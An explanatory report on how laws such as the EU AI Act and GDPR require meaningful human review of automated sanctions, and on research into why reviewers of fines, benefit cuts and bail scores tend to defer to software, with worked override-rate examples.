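The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

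The articles complement each other. A welfare agency can't meet its duty just by appointing a capable official if the screen offers only an "approve" button, and a supplier can't ensure that the agency gives the official enough time.

The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, the use of technology such as facial recognition to identify people from a distance. No one may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. Separate checks make it harder for one reviewer to rely on the other, but both may make the same mistake if they see the same blurred photograph.

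#### Which sanctions the Act covers

The EU AI Act applies only to systems that count as AI, and its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. It therefore probably doesn't cover the tariff for Dutch speeding fines or the American calculation of late-filing penalties. Robodebt's income averaging would probably have fallen outside it too, even though that system did far more harm than many machine-learning models have.

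The AI must also serve a purpose that the Act lists as high-risk. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, so it clearly covers a learned model that helps decide on a benefit cut. The recitals exclude AI that tax and customs authorities use specifically for administrative proceedings from the law enforcement category, which leaves much tax enforcement outside these rules. Cameras that recognise phones are harder to classify, because the listed law enforcement uses include assessing the reliability of evidence but don't clearly include detecting a traffic offence.

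The oversight rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that the Council adopted on 29 June and that entered into force on 27 July, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. They will now apply to the listed uses, including public benefits, from 2 December 2027, and systems already in use by then have longer to comply. Until the rules apply, a claimant in the EU has to rely on the GDPR and national administrative law.

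### What would prove a breach

Each test requires different evidence. Some breaches are visible in the software, but others only in records of how people work.

| Rule | What it requires of the human role | Evidence that would point to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| European guidelines on Article 22 | Authority, competence and real influence, using all relevant data | Files that contain only the software's output; no examples of reviewers examining anything else |
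| UK Act of 2025 | Meaningful involvement, taking account of profiling | Officials who sign decisions unread, especially those based on scores |
| California's regulations | Ability to interpret the output, actual analysis, authority to change the decision | No training; no access to other information; decisions issued before anyone opened the file |
| New York's 2024 text | Trained reviewers who understand the system and can change decisions | No training; rules that forbid changes |
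| Platform Work Directive | A human decision, and protection for overseers | A log in which software blocks the account first; discipline for overriding it |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets people understand and override the system | A screen with no way to reject the output |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competent, trained and supported people with authority | Nobody assigned to oversight, or far too few people for the caseload |

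The person who receives the sanction has almost none of this evidence. A letter with an official's name at the bottom doesn't show whether that official spent ten seconds or an hour on the case. Logs may show when someone opened the case file and what they looked at, but only if the authority records this. The Amsterdam court dealt with this by expecting Uber to provide evidence for its own account, and the Dutch regulator asked the tax administration to do the same. An American taxpayer, by contrast, gains nothing by showing that a supervisor approved a penalty carelessly, since the Tax Court requires only written approval.

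Figures showing that reviewers almost never change the software's proposals can support a claim of nominal review, but don't prove it on their own.

#### The reviewer's position and the reviewer's results

These tests mostly concern whether the reviewer has the training, information and power to intervene. They don't set a minimum share of errors that the review has to catch. Suppose a municipality's software proposes 1,000 benefit cuts, of which 100 are wrong. The officials reviewing them have good training, half an hour per case and full authority to reject a proposal. They examine every file and stop 20 of the wrongful cuts. The other 80 people lose money they were entitled to, but the municipality would probably pass every test in the table that applies to it.

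The British motorway cameras show how this can happen even with careful reviewers. A police officer with all the training and authority the law requires could still approve a wrongful speeding case, because the file contained no independent record of when the road sign changed. The duty to consider all relevant data comes closest to addressing this problem, but it is hard to apply when nobody yet knows which data are missing.

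There are good reasons to test the reviewer's position. An authority can arrange it before anyone suffers a wrongful sanction, and a court can check it without reinvestigating 1,000 cases to find the 100 that were wrong. A target for catching errors could also have strange effects, since reviewers of very accurate software would have few errors to catch. People such as a driver accused of fraud may reasonably want someone to consider their explanation, even if this doesn't make decisions more accurate on average.

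Some rules do cover results. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of automated decisions on workers at least every two years, with the involvement of workers' representatives. If the evaluation shows that decisions have infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps, which can include changing the software or no longer using it. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but the article doesn't specify how well oversight has to work. The Dutch draft guidance, which isn't binding, includes a section on testing and monitoring in its governance chapter.

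The GDPR addresses error rates more directly when no human reviews the decision. Under SCHUFA, a law authorising solely automated decisions must require measures that keep the risk of error low. This condition doesn't apply if the authority adds meaningful human review. The authority still has a general duty to use accurate data, but it doesn't have to show that its officials and software together make fewer mistakes than the software would alone.

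## Why reviewers tend to agree with the machine

Reviewers usually agree with software because it is right. When a reviewer approves a wrong sanction despite having the authority to stop it, people often blame automation bias. But the reviewer may also have stayed close to the first number they saw, had too little time, lacked a crucial piece of information, or had good reason to expect trouble for disagreeing. These causes need different remedies, since training a reviewer will not supply a record that is missing from the file.

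### Automation bias

The idea comes from aviation research in the 1990s. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied how people behave when a computer monitors the instruments for them, and distinguished two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid didn't report it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite information that contradicts it. A police officer who approves a seat-belt fine for an empty seat makes a commission error.

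Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published their best-known experiment in 1999 as *Does automation bias decision-making?* Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the results should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. Skitka's report to NASA, in *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students used a basic flight simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while they watched four gauges and a map. Over eight sessions they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

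The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, although they could have seen the mistake by looking at another part of the screen, and almost a quarter followed all six.

The students estimated that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when 94% were. Those who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people can distrust a machine in general and still leave individual decisions to it.

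Students who had the aid also performed better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Giving officials software could therefore reduce an authority's total mistakes while adding a new kind that the officials would not have made alone.

Skitka also reports a second experiment, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, which tested several precautions. Having a second person watch the screen made no measurable difference. Neither did telling participants that they must verify every instruction, or displaying the word "Verify" next to it. Participants who had omission and commission errors explained to them beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions, on average 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The explanation had no effect on how many events they missed.

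These results cast doubt on any rule that relies on a second signature or a reminder to check. However, the second person in the experiment also had to solve multiplication problems, and the two people worked on the task together. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about separate checks, such as those the EU's AI Act requires for biometric matches.

### Officials, experts and online volunteers

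Officials reviewing case files work in different conditions from students in a simulator, and experiments closer to public administration have produced less consistent results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave participants in the Netherlands a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the teachers. Some participants believed that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The first group did not follow the prediction more often than the second, which counts against the idea that people defer to advice simply because it comes from a machine.

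A second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. The researchers call this selective adherence. In an enforcement office, this would mean that officials check a fraud flag less critically when the claimant fits their idea of a fraudster. Human review would then miss more errors in the cases where a biased model is likely to make them.

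The researchers then repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. They again found no automation bias, and this time they found no selective adherence either. They suggest that officials were more alert to discrimination because the experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax administration had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. That is plausible, but it would mean that the result depends on recent events, and officials' alertness may have faded since.

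The results may conflict partly because the studies recruited different kinds of participants. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared experiments on AI-assisted decisions. Five of the experiments that found automation bias had recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing a task from their own job found much weaker automation bias or none. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the advice properly.

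A comparison of military cadets with civilians supports the same conclusion. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point identified a military target, saw advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to bias than a similar group from the general public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. This may be because cadets study the use of AI and expect to depend on such systems in combat. But they were not randomly assigned to West Point, so the difference could also reflect who applies there.

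Professional reviewers may also defer to the machine. An official who approves benefit cuts all day knows the subject and is doing a real job, but may gain as little from finding an error as an online worker does. Very accurate software may make matters worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people made more automation bias errors when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

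### Anchoring on the proposed number

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. It can affect even a reviewer who examines the whole file and disagrees with the software. Suppose an official would have set a fine of €150 without help, but the software proposes €400 and the official reduces it to €300. The agency's log would record this as a human correction, even though the proposal doubled the fine.

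*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect among 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI model's estimates to refer to. The estimates came from a real model, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

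The researchers then calculated how strongly each expert's final estimate depended on the expert's own earlier figure (a weight of 0.55) and on the AI's estimate (0.44). If two experts started from the same figure but one saw an AI estimate 10 points higher, that expert's final estimate would be 4.4 points higher on average.

Giving weight to advice is often sensible, and the AI's advice reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. But the experts also moved towards the AI's figure when their own had been closer to the truth. They moved less when the advice was poor, so they seem to have recognised some bad estimates without being able to ignore them completely.

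Some of these shifts had practical consequences. A common genetic test needs tissue with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without advice was wrong after seeing incorrect advice. In another 29, an expert corrected a wrong answer after seeing correct advice.

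The 7% figure is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the experts gave in to more than 7% of the wrong advice. But some of them might have changed their answers on a second look without any advice, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task unaided.

The order in which information appears probably matters too. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation before forming an opinion, and tend to decide more accurately when they form one first. Enforcement software usually shows reviewers a proposed sanction as soon as they open a case.

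### Too little time

Rosbach and colleagues also tested time pressure by giving the experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The experts abandoned a correct answer after wrong advice equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments in each condition. But in those cases their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Across all the images, the weight they gave to the AI's figure rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it.

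With only 19 cases on each side, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in frequency. A countdown on ten images is also milder pressure than a queue that never ends. If the pattern holds in enforcement, haste would do the most damage where the reviewer has to decide an amount, such as the size of an overpayment. There is less room for large errors with a fixed penalty, which is either right or wrong.

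Disagreeing with the machine also takes extra time and work, which can discourage reviewers from doing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. People who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer wrong suggestions.

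Many offices unintentionally make rejecting a sanction more work than approving it. Approving a sanction may take one click, while rejecting it requires a written explanation. If an official has 72 seconds per case and a rejection takes five minutes, each rejection uses the time allotted for about four cases.

### Missing information

The students in the flight simulator could always find the right answer on the screen. Most experiments on automation bias make the right answer available to participants, because researchers need to know that they could have done better. These experiments therefore don't measure how often reviewers agree with the machine for lack of any evidence against it. The officers who handled the British motorway cases had no such evidence, so automation bias doesn't explain their approvals.

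Reviewers may also have the information in the file but lack the time to find it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. A default judgment is a ruling for the claimant because the other side hasn't responded, and people sued over debts there respond in only 6% of cases. Staff have roughly four minutes per case to check over a dozen legal requirements in files that average about 55 pages. Trained assistants who later checked the same requirements for the study took 14.1 minutes.

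The researchers built an assistant that uses a large language model to assess each requirement. It quotes the passage its recommendation is based on and links to the page so that a reviewer can check it quickly. They then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each.

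Students with the assistant judged the requirements 6.0% more accurately and 25.9% faster. The improvement was greatest where they would otherwise have had to search many pages for one fact. For example, they made 62% fewer errors when checking whether the evidence supported the balance of the debt. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

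People and software together did better than either did alone on most requirements, which is encouraging. The quotations probably helped. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on a model's mistakes when shown explanations of its reasoning, and less when shown evidence they could check. But their trial didn't include an assistant without quotations, so it can't separate the effect of the quotations from that of the recommendations. The students also had an explicit checklist and more time than the court's staff. An assistant of this kind also can't help if the decisive document was never in the file.

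### When agreeing is the safer choice

A reviewer may doubt the software's proposal but approve it anyway, because agreeing with the software makes a mistake easier to defend. An official who follows a mistaken fraud flag can say they relied on the system, but if they cancel a flag and the claimant turns out to be a fraudster, the file shows that they ignored a warning.

The best evidence comes from American judges who decide on bail, the conditions on which a defendant can go free before trial. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares Kentucky cases in which judges received an algorithm-based recommendation with cases in which they didn't. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. The effect came from the recommendation itself, separately from the risk prediction behind it.

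Judges likely agree with lenient recommendations because these give them "cover" if the defendant later commits a crime, according to slides on an earlier version of the study. But Albright also found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score.

The study doesn't observe judges' motives, and a recommendation might also influence them by making one option more prominent. Bail also differs from most sanctions because a judge's mistake can become front-page news. An official who approves a wrongful €90 fine runs almost no risk, but their manager may count completed cases or ask about every rejection. These pressures can make agreement the easier choice even for an official with no tendency to trust machines.

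Telling reviewers they are accountable may not be enough to change this. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put professional pilots in a flight simulator and made some of them formally accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Pilots in the same study also tended to "remember" seeing expected indications that had not been there. This matters when an authority has to prove that a review was meaningful. An official could sincerely testify to having checked a bank statement that was never in the file, so a record made at the time is better evidence than the official's memory.

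### An invented office with 60,000 cases

Workload alone can limit what reviewers find, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose software at a benefits office flags 60,000 cases a month for a sanction, and 3% of its proposals, or 1,800, are wrong. A person must approve every sanction, and the office has 1,200 hours of reviewers' time each month, which allows an average of 72 seconds per case.

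A reviewer who sees 400 cases a day has 72 seconds for each, and about 12 of the 400 are wrong. Suppose reviewers working at this speed catch 20% of the errors and never reject a correct proposal. Of the office's 60,000 proposals, 1,800 are wrong, and reviewers stop 360 of these and approve the other 1,440. The override rate, the share of all proposals that reviewers change, is then 0.6%.

If a proper check takes 15 minutes, reviewing every case would take 15,000 hours a month, 12.5 times the 1,200 hours the office has. The office could instead check 4,800 cases properly, or 8% of the total. The number of errors it finds would then depend on how it chooses those cases. The table assumes that a 15-minute check finds every error.

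| How the office uses its 1,200 hours | Cases checked | Wrongful sanctions stopped | Wrongful sanctions approved | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 seconds for every case | 60,000 | 360 | 1,440 | 0.6% |
| 15 minutes for a random 8% | 4,800 | 144 | 1,656 | 0.24% |
| 15 minutes for a targeted 8% that contains 40% of the errors | 4,800 | 720 | 1,080 | 1.2% |

A random selection contains only 8% of the errors, so it protects fewer people than the quick look does, unless the quick look catches less than 8%. That is quite possible when the errors only appear in a claimant's letter or bank statements. Unlike the quick look, the random check also lets the office estimate how many of all proposals are wrong. From 144 errors in 4,800 cases, it can estimate about 3%, with a margin of roughly half a percentage point. Before that, the office might have mistaken its 0.6% override rate for the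 error rate.

Targeting stops twice as many wrongful sanctions as the quick look, provided the office can predict where the errors are. The office might select cases in which the claimant has sent an explanation, the address is old or the software has just changed. To match the quick look, the selected cases must contain at least 20% of all errors, so their error rate must be at least two and a half times the average. Targeting fails when the office doesn't know about a fault. If a programmer has copied an outdated rule into the software, the affected cases may look ordinary, and only a random check has a reasonable chance of including them.

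Both selective methods leave 55,200 sanctions without human review, so in the EU the office would need a law that authorises automated decisions. It might also need one for the quick look, if 72 seconds per case makes the review nominal.

### Why an override rate alone proves little

Suppose a second invented office also handles 60,000 cases a month, but only 0.6% of its software's proposals are wrong. Its reviewers make no mistakes, so they stop all 360 wrongful sanctions and override 0.6% of proposals. That is the same override rate as in the first office, where reviewers approved 1,440 wrongful sanctions. A third office could reach the same rate if its reviewers rejected 360 correct proposals and caught no errors.

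The reason is that the override rate combines three unknown quantities:

override rate = (share of proposals that are wrong × share of those that reviewers catch) + (share that are right × share of those that reviewers wrongly reject)

The override rate is 0.6% in both offices. In the first, the software is wrong in 3% of cases and reviewers override 20% of those errors. In the second, the software is wrong in 0.6% of cases and reviewers override every error. Neither office overrides correct proposals. The override rate therefore can't be used to judge the quality of review without knowing how often the software is wrong and whether the overrides were justified. The rate also depends on what the agency counts. With targeted checks, the first office could report an override rate of 1.2% of all proposals or 15% of those checked.

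A rejection rate of zero is more suspicious than a low one, but it still needs an independent check. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 randomly chosen requests for default judgment and found that the court had granted every one, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment altogether. Re-examining the files was necessary to reveal this failure, because a court that received 92 flawless requests would also have rejected none. The court was reviewing creditors' requests, not a machine's proposals, but the same reasoning applies.

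High override rates can also mislead, because they might look like proof of independent judgment even when most of the overrides are mistakes. In the trial with law students, unaided reviewers rejected 8 of the 11 cases that had such serious defects, but on the same requirements they also rejected around 35 that were sound. Their rejection rate was about 21%, and roughly four in five of those rejections were mistakes. Students with the assistant rejected fewer cases overall and caught 9 of the 11.

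Experienced decision-makers can have the same difficulty. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated how well bail judges did when they departed from an algorithm's recommendation. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining judges improved on it, so some people evidently notice things the algorithm misses. An agency has to re-examine a sample of both the proposals its reviewers rejected and the ones they approved to tell which kind of reviewer it has, because counting overrides doesn't show whether they were right.

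## How often officials overrule automated decisions in practice

Published figures on human review of proposed sanctions mostly cover how many proposals reviewers reject. They seldom cover how long reviewers spend on a case or whether they were right to approve the sanctions they did. Rejection rates vary widely, and some are much higher than the usual picture of officials approving everything suggests.

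### Rejection rates in fines and benefits

Three of the systems described earlier have usable figures.

| Sanction | Reviewers | Share rejected | Later check of approved cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland phone and seat-belt fines, 2024 | The supplier's staff, then the state revenue office | About 95%, then 17% of the rest | Weekly comparison of the software with human assessments |
| Athens phone, seat-belt and similar fines, April and May 2026 | Police officers | About 76% | Drivers' objections |
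| Australian benefit penalties, April 2022 to July 2024 | Services Australia officials | 27% | A review of the 985 unlawful cancellations |

The camera figures show that people reject a machine's proposals when its errors are frequent and obvious. The Australian figure is weaker evidence about deference to software, because officials were mostly checking failures reported by people at employment services providers.

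Like any override rate, these figures don't show what share of the errors the reviewers caught. Suppose every rejection by the Queensland revenue office was correct. If 2% of the fines it issued were wrong, the office caught 91% of the errors that reached it, but if 10% were wrong, it caught 67%.

The later checks in the table don't fill this gap. The Australian review examined whether people should have kept their payments, not whether officials had judged their excuses correctly. Michigan's review of its fraud findings comes closer, but its error rates exclude accusations that staff had already rejected.

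### Four minutes per file in Los Angeles

The best check of approved cases comes from a court where no software proposed the outcome. Worledge and colleagues re-examined 188 default judgments that the Los Angeles court had granted to debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. They had three trained readers check each file separately and treated the majority view as correct.

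The study found that the court should have refused 4% of the judgments outright, for example because the creditor had sued too late or essential evidence was missing. In 10%, the creditor had asked for more than its original complaint allowed, so the court should have reduced the amount. Another 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected before getting a judgment. Most of these errors were technical, and many of the people sued may well have owed the money.

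The court's staff review as many as 30,000 such requests a year. If the 4% holds for all of them, about 1,200 people a year are ordered to pay on claims that the court should have refused. Such a judgment can lead to deductions from wages, so it can affect the debtor much as a penalty would.

The researchers estimated the four minutes per case from the number of weekly requests and the hours staff had to review them. Some staff may spend ten minutes on a difficult file and one on an easy file. The readers' judgments were also imperfect. Before the researchers took the majority view, readers agreed with each other on 88 to 100% of cases, depending on the requirement.

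Automation bias can't explain these errors, since there was no machine to defer to. Reviewers handle many automated sanctions under the same conditions, with little time for each file and no reply from the person concerned.

An audit like this also takes fairly little staff time. Three readers who each spend 14.1 minutes per file need about 130 hours in total to check 188 files. An authority that issues millions of fines could spare that time, although cases that depend on a claimant's explanation would take longer to check than debt files.

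### How Polish counsellors used a computer's profile

The tool Poland used from 2014 to 2019 to classify unemployed people is a standard example of human review that changed few decisions. Its result determined what help people could get and whether they had to look for work to keep their free health insurance, though the tool did not impose sanctions.

In *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska reconstructed the method from leaked documents and material that the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing the ministry. A counsellor at the local employment office completed a 24-question form. Eight answers, such as age, education and missed appointments, came from the person's registration. The counsellor interviewed the person and chose the other 16 answers from fixed lists.

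Each answer carried 0 to 8 points, and a higher total supposedly meant the person was harder to employ. Up to 22 points put someone in the first profile, 23 to 59 in the second, and 60 or more in the third. Being a woman added one point, and saying you had registered mainly to get health insurance added four.

The Berlin research institute HIIG reports that 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the second could apply for the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. People in the third could get almost none of it, but they kept their health insurance without having to look for work and could not be sanctioned for not looking. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that this may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year.

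Counsellors could change the profile, but the rules made this difficult, according to HIIG. GISWatch's civil-society report *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) found that many counsellors treated the computer as the "ultimate decision maker", while others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment. Some adjusted it to suit what the unemployed person wanted. In an official evaluation, 44% of staff called the tool useless in their daily work, so many who accepted its results probably had little faith in them.

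Even an exact override rate would miss some of this discretion, because counsellors supplied most of the answers. For example, a woman who wants a training course might score 61 points, which puts her in the third profile. Seven of those points come from her answer that she has no chance of finding work and that the office should find her a job. If the counsellor discusses this with her and instead records that she has a chance but needs support, her total falls to 54 and she moves into the second profile. The counsellor has in effect changed the result, but the log would record it as accepted.

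A counsellor who dislikes someone can also choose the less favourable answer, and the result will still look like the computer's. Welfare officials who enter the facts for a benefit sanction have similar influence, so a review that begins with the software's proposal may miss the decisive choice, made when the facts were entered.

A correct profile is also hard to define, because there is no record of a person's true "employability" to compare with the score, whereas an auditor can establish whether a driver held a phone. The main objections were to the system itself, which would have treated people unfairly even if counsellors had corrected every mistaken answer. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska note that Poland's Supreme Audit Office considered the exclusion of the third group discriminatory. The Constitutional Court ruled against the legislation behind the tool in 2018, and the government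 abandoned the tool in 2019.

### A British tool that makes rejection more work

The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what officials should do next about a migrant. Most of these enforcement and casework decisions are not sanctions in the narrow sense, but a mistake can be just as serious. Privacy International, the campaign group that published *Automating the hostile environment*, spent a year requesting information about the tool. Training materials it obtained mention deportations, immigration bail conditions, and cases under the settlement scheme for EU citizens.

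Officials have to give an explanation when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one. They also have more time to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argues that, with a large backlog, this encourages officials to approve recommendations without looking at them critically.

The Home Office describes the tool differently in an explanation quoted by the ICO, the British data protection regulator. It says IPIC applies business rules to select records and lists them in order of priority, and managers can narrow the selection to fit operational needs. A member of staff then decides whether the proposed action is appropriate. The Home Office says there are no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject. It also says IPIC is not trained, involves no profiling and is not an automated decision-making tool.

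Both accounts can be true. A department can have no target for acceptances and still press staff to clear cases, which favours accepting because it is quicker. It is also reasonable to ask officials to explain rejections, since their reasons can help the department find a faulty rule. But the department learns nothing this way about recommendations that officials wrongly accept. It could ask for a short reason for every decision, or for rejections and a random sample of acceptances, so that rejecting a recommendation would no longer stand out as the harder choice.

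The quality of the records also matters. Privacy International cites thousands of past cases in which the Home Office's systems listed people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. A business rule will run as normal even when the record shows another person's status. The official can catch the mistake only by checking the person's identity against another source, and the person is unlikely to warn them if they don't know the tool exists.

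The asymmetry is good evidence that officials are under pressure to agree, but it doesn't show how they respond. Privacy International gives neither an acceptance rate nor review times, and a conscientious official may reject a bad recommendation despite the extra work. In August 2025 the group complained to the regulator about IPIC and a second tool for reviewing electronic monitoring (*Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), an October 2026 survey for the Open Rights Group, another campaign organisation, still listed IPIC among the tools that the Home Office was using or testing.

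### American judges and risk scores

The data on American judges is much better, and it suggests the opposite. Many American courts give judges a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. One common instrument, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), adds up points for nine factors. The judge sees the resulting recommendation but can ignore it.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on scores that predict reoffending, most of it published between 2010 and 2025. The best test so far is a randomised trial of 1,891 cases, in which judges received the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in only some cases. When judges received the recommendation, they departed from it 30% of the time. They made about as many mistakes in predicting reoffending with it as without it, and this held for men and women and across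 racial groups.

Judges would often have made the same choice without seeing the recommendation, so the 70% does not measure its influence. The comparison of mistakes is more informative. If judges had followed many bad recommendations against their better judgment and gained nothing from the good ones, they should have made more errors with the PSA than without it. They did not, although some harm and an equal amount of help could have cancelled out in the average.

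#### Whether the departures were right

Researchers can't easily tell which overrides improved a decision. Courts can observe whether released defendants return, but not whether jailed defendants would have returned if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe studies that address this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges who were randomly assigned similar cases.

Whether overriding a tool improves decisions depends on the tool and the court. One analysis found that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) on its own made more mistakes than the judges and recommended cash bail too often, so judges would have made worse decisions if they had always followed it. By contrast, Angelova and colleagues had earlier found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it.

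Angelova and colleagues also examined how judges who made good overrides differed from the others, drawing on details in case reports that the algorithm had not used. The better judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will break the conditions of release. The study covered only 62 judges, but it suggests that extra information helps people who recognise which details matter and misleads others.

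Most sanctions are easier to audit because they depend on past facts, such as whether a car was speeding or a claimant had reported a job. An auditor can often establish these facts whichever way the official decided. Researchers have nevertheless measured judges' errors far more carefully than those of officials who approve fines.

#### Departures that make the punishment harsher

Virginia's sentencing tool is a closer comparison for automated sanctions than bail tools are. Since 2003, it has identified low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges frequently departed from its recommendations. Defendants' age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient departures, and Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences.

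In a simulation, always following the tool led to shorter sentences, less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending. The judges' departures from the tool therefore seem to have made punishment harsher overall. This result is tentative because the simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. Still, a person facing a sanction doesn't always benefit when a human disagrees with the software. A system that only allows reviewers to cancel or reduce a penalty avoids this problem.

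The tool's influence in Virginia also declined over time. If judges had gradually come to depend on it, one would expect the opposite.

#### How little judges rely on the scores

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. Frequent departures from the recommendation show that judges aren't simply copying it, but they don't rule out automation bias.

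Albright's finding that recommendations influenced decisions in marginal Kentucky cases is less reassuring. The overall effect could still be small if most cases are not marginal, but recommendations can matter a good deal to the people whose cases are.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite an analysis of 22 observational studies that linked the use of risk tools to less imprisonment (odds ratio 0.63). They call the reduction small, but taken at face value it would lower an imprisonment rate of 40% to about 30%, which is not small for the people concerned. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Courts also often introduce these tools as part of a wider reform, so the tools may not have caused the whole reduction.

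The review is not an exhaustive search of the literature, and nearly all of its evidence comes from the United States. It covers a few instruments, most of them simple points systems. The results may not apply to a language model that writes a persuasive draft of the decision for the judge to sign.

### What judges have that other reviewers often lack

The departure rates don't show that judges are more independent than officials. The judges' 30% is close to the 27% in the Australian benefit cases, and Greek police officers rejected far more. Judges' different working conditions are a better reason to expect more of them.

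Judges have protected jobs, and no manager is supposed to ask why they disagreed with a score. Officials may have a supervisor who tracks completed cases, and in the British system officials have to account for each rejection. Judges also often have to defend their decisions in public, or at least in front of the people affected, which makes it harder to rely on a score without explanation, while the official who approves a camera fine is usually anonymous.

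Another difference is the hearing, where a defendant or lawyer can tell the judge that the record is wrong or that the defendant has a job waiting, and the judge can ask questions. An official who approves a fine on a screen usually has only the information the authority collected. Even a short hearing can give the judge information to weigh against the score, though it can also create misleading impressions, for example through the defendant's manner.

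How often officials overrule a system may also depend on whether its output looks like a prediction or a fact. A risk score is openly a prediction, and a judge has good reason to doubt it. In a review of six bail instruments, the usual measure of accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, which means that a defendant who later got into trouble would get a higher score than one who did not about two times in three. But an official who reads that a claimant "failed to declare income" sees what looks like an established fact, even if the software inferred it from an average.

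Judges who resist a computer's advice can still follow someone else's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but relied almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of about three quarters of the participants. Such shortcuts need not lead to bad decisions, but they suggest that a judge who ignores the computer's advice may not be examining the whole case.

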